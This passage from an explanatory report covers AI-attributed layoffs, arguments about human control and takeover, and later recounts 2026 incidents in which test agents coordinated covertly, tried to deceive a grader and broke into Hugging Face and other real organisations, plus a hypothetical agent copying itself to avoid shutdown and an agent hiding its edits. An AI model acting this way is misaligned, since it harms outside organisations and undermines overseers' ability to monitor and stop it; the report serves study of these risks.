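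Even the higher AI figures are small compared with total US layoffs. Employers attributed about 13,000 cuts a month to AI in 2026. UA.News' *US unemployment falls to 4.1% amid layoffs and automation* reports an official count of about 1.6 million layoffs in September, so cuts attributed to AI come to less than 1% of layoffs in a typical month.

Counts of announced cuts also leave out later hiring. If a firm dismisses 100 support staff and then hires 80 engineers, Challenger counts 100 cuts. Technology firms announced 178,450 cuts by the end of November, more than any other industry. But IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that an index of software job advertisements from the recruitment site Indeed rose from 61.1 in May 2025 to 78.1 in October 2026.

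### When employers blame AI for ordinary cuts

A manager who lays people off because sales are falling worries her investors. If she says instead that AI lets the company do the same work with fewer people, the share price may rise. Critics call this "AI-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Investors do seem to reward talk of AI. For example, shares in the shoemaker Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). That was a change of business rather than a layoff, but it shows why a manager might want to mention AI.

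People can also lose their jobs because of spending on AI, even if AI does none of their work. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves, it was replacing "the money for those roles". UA.News reports that in 2026 Meta eliminated 8,000 positions and moved 7,000 employees into AI-related roles, and that Cisco cut 4,000 jobs while redirecting investment towards AI. If a company dismisses a recruiter to pay for a data centre, AI is part of the reason she lost her job, but her dismissal isn't evidence that AI can do her work. The company might hire recruiters again if the data centre proves a bad investment.

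It is usually hard to tell these cases apart from outside, but it helps to check whether the company says which tasks AI has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast want layoff plans to name the work that AI changes. Outsiders can try to verify a specific statement such as "the software now reads 70% of claims", whereas "we are becoming an AI-first organisation" is too vague to check.

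### When employers don't mention AI

Employers can also leave AI out of their stated reasons for job cuts when it did play a part. Blaming AI upsets the remaining staff and can attract attention from unions and politicians. Two of Challenger's other categories, "restructuring" and "cost-cutting", together covered about 85,000 cuts in the first five months of 2026, nearly as many as were attributed to AI. Either could easily include jobs whose work AI now does.

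New York State requires companies to notify it before a large layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. By early 2026, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices, and none had ticked the box. Nationally, employers had by then attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI.

Perhaps none of these companies replaced anyone in New York with AI. But a statement to the state has different consequences from one to investors, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against ticking a box it could leave blank. A manager could also sincerely believe that AI was not the reason for the cuts if it only made them easier.

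Amazon's statements about AI and its office jobs vary so much that naming a single cause for its October 2025 layoffs would be a guess. In June 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees to expect fewer office jobs because of AI. When the company cut about 14,000 of those jobs that October, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to culture.

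The most serious omission from Challenger's count is jobs that employers stop filling, which they don't have to announce. Most of the gap among young workers in the payroll data arose this way, so the count could miss most of AI's effect on employment even if every employer were honest.

### Comparing the counts

Challenger has recorded 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Goldman Sachs has counted about 208,000 AI-linked cuts since May 2023. The two counts probably include many of the same announcements, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is right, and both are too high if companies exaggerate AI's role.

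Goldman's other estimate, that AI replaced about 25,000 jobs a month, is a better check because it doesn't depend on what employers say. It is roughly twice the monthly average of cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026. Goldman's figure should be higher because it includes hiring that never happened, so the two are compatible. But the two figures have such different weaknesses that their agreement could be coincidence.

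### What happened after the announcements

A company's later behaviour is often more informative than its announcement. If it dismisses people on the claim that AI can do their work, and then has to hire them back, the claim was wrong or at least premature.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system that answers phone calls. It claimed that the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the 45 workers keep them.

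The bank at least partly misjudged demand. Even if the AI handled 2,000 calls a week, the bank would still have needed the staff if weekly calls grew by more than that. The bank might also never have reversed its decision without a union that could check the claim against what its members saw at work, and most dismissed workers in the United States don't have a union.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The figure of 700 was a calculation, not a count of people dismissed, and outside contractors employed most of the agents. The figures work out at about 150 chats per agent per working day, so many of the chats were probably very short.

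In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna reversed its policy of relying on AI for nearly everything and began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept most of the automation, including the assistant, and by November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Many accounts nevertheless treat the reversal as proof that the AI failed.

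At Salesforce, an American software company, the cuts seem to have lasted. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed him to reduce customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The AI had handled about 1.5 million conversations, with customer ratings similar to those for human staff. The company added that it had moved hundreds of people to other departments and no longer needed to fill many support vacancies, so fewer than 4,000 people were dismissed. Salesforce also sells these AI agents to other companies, which gives it a reason to describe its experience favourably.

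Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, went furthest, announcing in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs and keep just under 6,000. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that AI tools had changed what it takes to run a company. The share price jumped by about a fifth. Unlike the other three companies, Block was cutting jobs of nearly every kind, so outsiders couldn't check whether AI had taken over the work by looking at a single task, such as answering chats. Block had also grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later. If it hired too many people during the pandemic, it would have had good reason to shrink without AI. Even after the cuts, it employed over 50% more people than at the end of 2019.

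These four cases are not a fair sample, because journalists look for embarrassing reversals and a company that replaces people successfully has little reason to keep talking about it. The Klarna and Commonwealth Bank reversals also date from 2025, before the large improvements in AI agents during 2026. They are good evidence that managers overestimated AI then, but a manager who says today that AI can replace workers might be right.

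### What employers say in surveys

Surveys have an advantage over announcements because they also reach companies that have nothing to announce, and because companies can't use anonymous answers to raise their share price.

In the winter of 2023–24, the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular survey of a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. It asked firms that used AI whether they had used it for tasks that employees used to do, and whether it had changed their headcount. About 27% had given AI some of their employees' tasks, but only about 5% reported any change in headcount, up or down. The great majority of firms that gave tasks to AI therefore had not cut jobs as a result. AI mostly meant chatbots at the time, so the 5% is probably too low for firms using agents in late 2026.

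The share of firms that cut staff can also be very different from the share of jobs lost. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 firms, 990 have five employees each and ten have 10,000 each. If AI leads only the ten large firms to cut staff, by 5% each, 1% of firms report a cut but almost 5% of all jobs disappear. A firm with five employees can hardly cut staff in response to a small saving of time, which may amount to only a tenth of one job.

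The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta took part in a larger international survey, published in February 2026, of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

A 0.7% fall would be about 1.1 million jobs, since American payrolls include roughly 160 million people. That is nearly eight times the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If the losses were concentrated in customer service and other office work, they could eliminate a large share of the jobs in those occupations with little change in total employment.

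Executives know their budgets, but they may still predict their own headcount badly because they don't know what AI will be able to do in 2028 or how many customers they will have. The same researchers also asked employees, who expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Either the executives are planning cuts that their employees haven't heard about, or one of the two groups is wrong about whether AI will increase or reduce employment.

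### What workers say

In a YouGov poll reported by Dixon, about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If the same share held across 160 million people, 4.8 million would have lost a job to AI, more than twenty times Challenger's total for the same years.

The 3% is only about 38 people. Allowing for chance alone, the true share could be anywhere between about 2% and 4%, which is still millions of workers. A bigger problem is that a few people always misread the question or click the wrong answer, which makes polls unreliable for rare events. Suppose 1% of the workers, about 12 people, really had lost a job to AI. If 2% of the other 1,238 answered yes by mistake, that would add 25 people, and the poll would still show 3%. The real number would then be 1.6 million instead of 4.8 million.

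Such a poll can also do little to check Challenger's count. If the count of 214,218 cuts were exactly right and each cut had cost one person a job, a perfect poll of 1,250 workers would find fewer than two of those people.

Workers who didn't see the decision being made may also not know why they lost their jobs. A clerk whose manager blames a restructuring may suspect the new software, and she might be right. A translator whose agency stops calling may blame AI when the agency has lost its biggest client. But workers know things that their employers don't publish, such as whether the AI really does the work or colleagues abroad now do it. Staff at the Commonwealth Bank, for example, knew that customers were still phoning.

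A poll like this barely captures the effect on people who never got a job, because they can't report losing one. Payroll records suggest that this group is the worst affected.

Fear of losing a job is much more common than a reported loss. In the New York Federal Reserve's survey of consumers, workers' average estimate of their chance of losing their job within a year had risen to 13.9% by autumn 2026, according to UA.News, although unemployment was only 4.1%. The question doesn't mention AI, and prices and interest rates were also rising. But the fear of being replaced can affect even workers who keep their jobs, because they may accept lower pay or stay in a job they dislike.

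## Who is in control when AI replaces human work

A worker who loses her job to AI may feel that a machine has beaten her, but a manager decided to dismiss her. The manager could have kept her, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia eventually kept its 45 phone staff. After an autonomous takeover, nobody could change course like this. Four questions help to tell the two situations apart:

- Who decided to use the system?
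- Whose goal does it serve?
- Who can stop it?
- Who holds the money, computers or authority it gains?

If the answer to all four questions is a person or an organisation, people are directing the AI, no matter how badly it treats someone. In a full takeover, people may have switched the system on, but they no longer set its goal, cannot stop it and do not hold what it gains. The last of these three cases is hypothetical.

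| | Layoff in an email office | Automated benefits decision | System that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to use it? | The manager | The agency | The company, for a different purpose |
| Whose goal does it serve? | The firm's | The agency's | A goal the company no longer endorses |
| Who can stop it? | The manager, at any time | The agency, while claimants can only appeal | Nobody at the company |
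| Who holds what it gains? | The firm's owners | The government | The system, through accounts it controls |

The dismissed clerk has no say under any of these answers. AI is under "human control" as long as somebody controls it, even if that person doesn't care what happens to her.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automated benefits decisions can do. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand money back from people on benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so the scheme treated her as having hidden income while on benefits. Government lawyers had doubted that this method was legal before the scheme began. Officials could have stopped it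 at any time, but it ran for about four years, and the government later agreed to repay about 470,000 debts.

People can also fail to stop a system because they don't notice what it is doing. Suppose an agency's AI decides 10,000 claims a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Staff who check 100 random claims a day will find a mistake about once every ten days, by which time about 100 people have received a wrong decision. The technology publisher O'Reilly has a commentary on this risk of scale. Software can reject thousands of qualified women and minority applicants at once, whereas employers used to need a person to reject each one.

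For the third case, suppose a company tells an agent to sell as many subscriptions as possible, then decides to shut it down. The agent has already copied itself to a server that it rents with customers' money, and the copy keeps selling. Shutdown would prevent further sales, so the agent has a reason to copy itself even if it doesn't fear death. The company has lost control, but this is not yet a takeover, because the firm that owns the server can disconnect it and the police can freeze the account. It would become a takeover if nobody could remove the agent and it kept gaining resources.

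People disagree about how close real systems are to this. After AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treated the attack as an ordinary kind of technological failure, while 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* took such incidents as signs that people are losing control of AI agents.

### Does beating people at a task lead to takeover?

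A chess program receives a position and returns a move. It can't rent a server or write to a bank, and it wouldn't gain either ability by playing better chess. Narrow outperformance therefore doesn't lead to takeover by itself. Other abilities matter much more:

- **Long plans:** the system would have to pursue a goal for weeks or months and recover when a step fails.
- **Computer intrusion:** it could use other people's machines, or copy itself where its developer can't reach it.
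- **Persuasion:** people could give it passwords, sign contracts for it or carry out physical work.
- **Getting money and computing power:** it would have to pay for what it couldn't steal, and AI can't run without computers and electricity.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would escape control. On this view, most goals it might have would require a lot of energy and computing, so even a harmless-sounding goal could bring it into conflict with people. Many who hold this view also think nobody could regain control.

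Breadth matters more than the best score because a system could fail at whichever of these four abilities it is worst at. Suppose a takeover requires all four, and a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the chances are independent, it succeeds overall about 66% of the time. A system that is certain to succeed at three but has only a 5% chance at the fourth succeeds overall 5% of the time.

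This calculation probably makes uneven systems look too safe, because a system can use one ability to make up for the lack of another. A system that can't break into a computer might persuade an employee to let it in, or pay a criminal to do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that AI will become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. Several systems with different strengths could also work together. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the people who would try to stop these systems.

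Progress at one task can also carry over to others. A language model that gets better at writing software will probably get better at finding flaws in other people's software too. High scores on office tasks are therefore some evidence of dangerous abilities, but testing those abilities directly gives much better evidence.

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on how well people can contain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap,

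*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

where *C*_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap grows whenever AI's capabilities improve faster than control does. Nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula can't tell us how much danger there is. A growing gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate either. In made-up units, if capability rises from 2 to 5 while control rises from 10 to 11, the gap grows from −8 to −6, but control is still well ahead.

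The same paper warns that limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software could only trade shares. Staff stopped it, but by then the firm needed rescuing. A narrow system can therefore get out of control and do serious harm even if it has no way to take power.

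### Why people might keep control

The best-known argument that people will stay in charge is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but gradually. They distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what it can change in the world). A model that could run a company has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the accounts. They predict that "control will primarily be in the hands of people and organizations", and that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

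Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without necessarily aligning it (giving it goals that match what people want). Suppose an AI agent issues refunds from a bank account with a payment limit of $500 a day. The bank will block any payment over that limit, whatever the agent's goal, and it doesn't need to understand the model to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor want engineers to use many such methods, including monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that such control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

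They also think people will be slow to hand over important decisions. For example, a majority of American doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Doctors who rely on bad advice can lose lawsuits and their licences. These figures are old for AI, but they show that the number of users can greatly exaggerate how much people have delegated.

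Critics attack different parts of the argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish expects profit and US-China rivalry to overcome the barriers that slow AI's adoption. Oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* asks what role would remain for human brainpower if AI took over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, Apple's long-time chief executive.

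Competition may push firms to give up human control when it is expensive. The $500 limit costs little, but if a firm must have a person approve every action of agents that work a hundred times faster than she does, competitors that let their agents act alone can undercut it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that bad control is also expensive. The driverless-taxi company Cruise lost its Californian permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxis a year later. Waymo, which had been more cautious, kept growing. But the Cruise accident was easy to see and to trace to the company. If an AI system gradually makes a company's hiring worse, there may be no accident to investigate, so the company has less reason to pay for supervision.

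Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Either prediction could count against them if it proves wrong. The one about persuasion matters more for human control, but it is hard to judge because people often disagree about what someone's interests are. A system might also gain a great deal by persuading people to do things that benefit them, such as accepting its money to run a server.

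*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that outside bottlenecks will prevent AI from becoming superintelligent by improving itself, since better technical design wouldn't remove them. But it acknowledges that its view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. This matters because, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research.

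### Losing influence without a takeover

People could keep every system on a tight leash and still lose control of where society is going. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this possibility in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human work.
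3. If AI does the work, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that help it replace more.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps to the point where they can't meet their basic needs.

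The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, which are easiest to understand through taxes. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of the income from capital, such as profits. Out of a national income of 100, it collects 18 from wages and 8 from capital, so wages supply 69% of its revenue. If AI reduces the workers' share of income to 10%, the government collects 3 from wages and 18 from capital, and wages supply only 14%. Its revenue then depends much less on having educated, healthy workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

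Governments also need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI would remove this limit. Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they are gone. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example of ideas spreading through machines. "Sydney" was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and people did much of the spreading.

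Every step could count as under human direction by the four questions. A manager decides to use AI, it serves her firm's goals, she can switch it off, and the owners keep the profits. But switching it off wouldn't stop the wider process, and her competitors may then put her out of business. Aligning each AI system with its user wouldn't solve this, because people as a whole could still lose influence even if every system did what its user asked.

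Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society can rescue another. If AI takes people's wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. People might lose their say even while living very comfortably. Prosperity might even make the danger harder to notice. In a simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

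Governments look after some people who do little paid work, such as pensioners, whom politicians often treat better than the young because pensioners vote. Norway has also stayed a democracy despite its oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that no country has tested the argument. If strong institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens, they might survive the loss of others.

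*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Such progress depends on chip factories, power stations and trade, so AI development might stall if society deteriorates badly enough. This objection is stronger against scenarios of gradual collapse than against those in which the economy thrives and only human influence shrinks.

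The argument is also hard to check, because its proponents can interpret good years as merely coming before the decline. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements such as the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised, but nobody publishes reliable national figures for either. Payroll records up to mid-2026 show fewer young people entering some jobs. This is far short of the loss of economic importance that the argument depends on, so the process would have to speed up enormously to disempower people by 2031.

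### A few people using AI to take power

People could also lose their say because others take it from them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. A coup has always needed many helpers. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

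Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state or chief executive might replace staff with AI that obeys no one else. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a system, and a government might then deploy it in its army without knowing whom it will obey in a crisis. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

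The answer to each of the four questions is still a person, but it is the same few people each time. This differs from an autonomous AI takeover, but the difference might matter little to everyone else. Job displacement matters here because each worker an organisation needs is also someone who could object or report a crime. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one future Anthropic has sketched, in which people still set the direction but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Doing that work would then involve at least 9,900 fewer people who could refuse to take part.

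Anyone trying to seize power with AI in the next few years would face serious obstacles. Most weapons still need human crews. Several companies sell models of similar strength, so it would be hard for one group to keep a large lead. Developers and governments can also build AI that refuses illegal orders, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and prevent any one person from controlling the strongest systems. These measures would work best before armies and ministries depended on AI. A leader who already controls the government would be the hardest to stop, because he could order officials to remove the safeguards.

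A successful plot might also lead to an AI takeover. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. If the AI had a different goal, the plotters would have removed the people best placed to stop it.

### How much people hand over now

The best figures on delegation come from Anthropic's Economic Index. *Economic Index primitives* explains that Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, including how much autonomy the user gave the AI. Anthropic is therefore publishing measurements made by an AI system that it sells.

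Ordinary users haven't steadily handed over more of their work to AI. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43% of use was automated and 57% was complementary in the first edition of Anthropic's index. The automated share rose to about half later that year, but PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts complementary use at 53% of conversations in February 2026.

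Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of this use was automated. That is unsurprising, because these connections exist largely to let software send work to the model without anyone typing. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found slightly more complementary use in both kinds of traffic than three months before. According to PPC Land, automation among businesses fell sharply, but part of the fall reflected a change in how workflows were classified.

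These percentages don't measure loss of control, because someone who automates a task can usually stop doing so at any time. They also count conversations, so a two-minute translation counts as much as a full day of work by an agent. If a few people start giving agents very long tasks, the amount of unsupervised work can multiply while the automated share barely changes.

Delegation is growing much faster inside Anthropic. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, so people could still correct or stop it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has confirmed the figure. The rise is probably too large for rating errors to explain entirely, but the exact share is unreliable, and Anthropic is not a typical employer.

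The figure matters most for the dispute over self-improving AI. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to building it. AI that leads a quarter of one company's research under supervision is still far from AI that improves itself without people, but the figure makes their position harder to defend than it was a year earlier.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This gives the company a reason to let AI do more of the reviewing, as the software company with the doubling target did. Anthropic can still halt its own systems, but it argued in June 2026 that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. It therefore called for a way for companies in several countries to slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so.

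## Cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions

A company can stop an AI system only if somebody notices that it needs stopping. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise it. Anthropic and a British government institute then found that agents in their own tests had also attacked outsiders. In each case, nobody had asked the agents to attack a real organisation. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the agents, but it is detailed and often embarrassing to them.

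### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was unrelated to Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. An agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text, called the flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do, and tried to seal each agent off from the internet and from the other agents.

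ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI notes in its technical report of August 2026 that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent stuck on an impossible task found on 8 July that it could leave notes where other agents would see them. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000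 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others. "Recruiters" pressed agents that were running low on budget to give up their own tasks for an experiment that might help the rest.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and got full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had no such grader, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive one, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

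OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the grader worked, since many had already concluded that their task had no solution. The agents already had the flags, which fits METR's account better. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test score. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

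About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents took part in the attack, but most of the others never used the message board. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although METR found that they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few may have refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

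The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also misused an account and a rented computer belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken over part of its own research systems, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in Hugging Face had announced. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July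 it had stopped all use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as a record of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The first came on 8 May, outside any hacking test, when an agent in training couldn't open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and tried to break through to the internet. Within a week, agents were leaving one another notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed.

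On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided it didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI erased the message board and fixed the weakness it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day.

They could rebuild it so quickly partly because training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which is useful when the assigned task is possible.

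METR's investigation has serious limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published text. The three investigators had over a thousand transcripts, most extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and can't rule out that the model lied. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wants independent investigators to have the kind of access that official crash investigators get in the United States, by law if companies won't agree.

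### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

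Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and took login details and several hundred rows of data from it. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, one of which gave it a way into a security firm. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped by itself when it concluded that the systems were real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

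Anthropic first argued that these cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, after more experiments, it withdrew much of this defence. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also reran the case of the research model that had stopped. In most reruns the model kept attacking, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

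The same review added a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic's first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. None of the four cases involved agents working together, pursuing a goal beyond the assigned task or trying to evade oversight. METR has agreed to investigate them independently.

### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

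Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate failures. The agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to support the change and pressured a real volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. Agents also left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

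AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the exercise look impossible without going beyond its limits. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It has found no harm from the runs, but admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

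The misbehaviour was far more frequent in AISI's exercise than at Anthropic, which found six such runs among the 141,006 in its first review. But the two counts are hard to compare, because Anthropic's covers every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI's covers a single exercise in which every agent was deliberately given access. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often agents misbehave in an office.

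### Government websites and Medicare files

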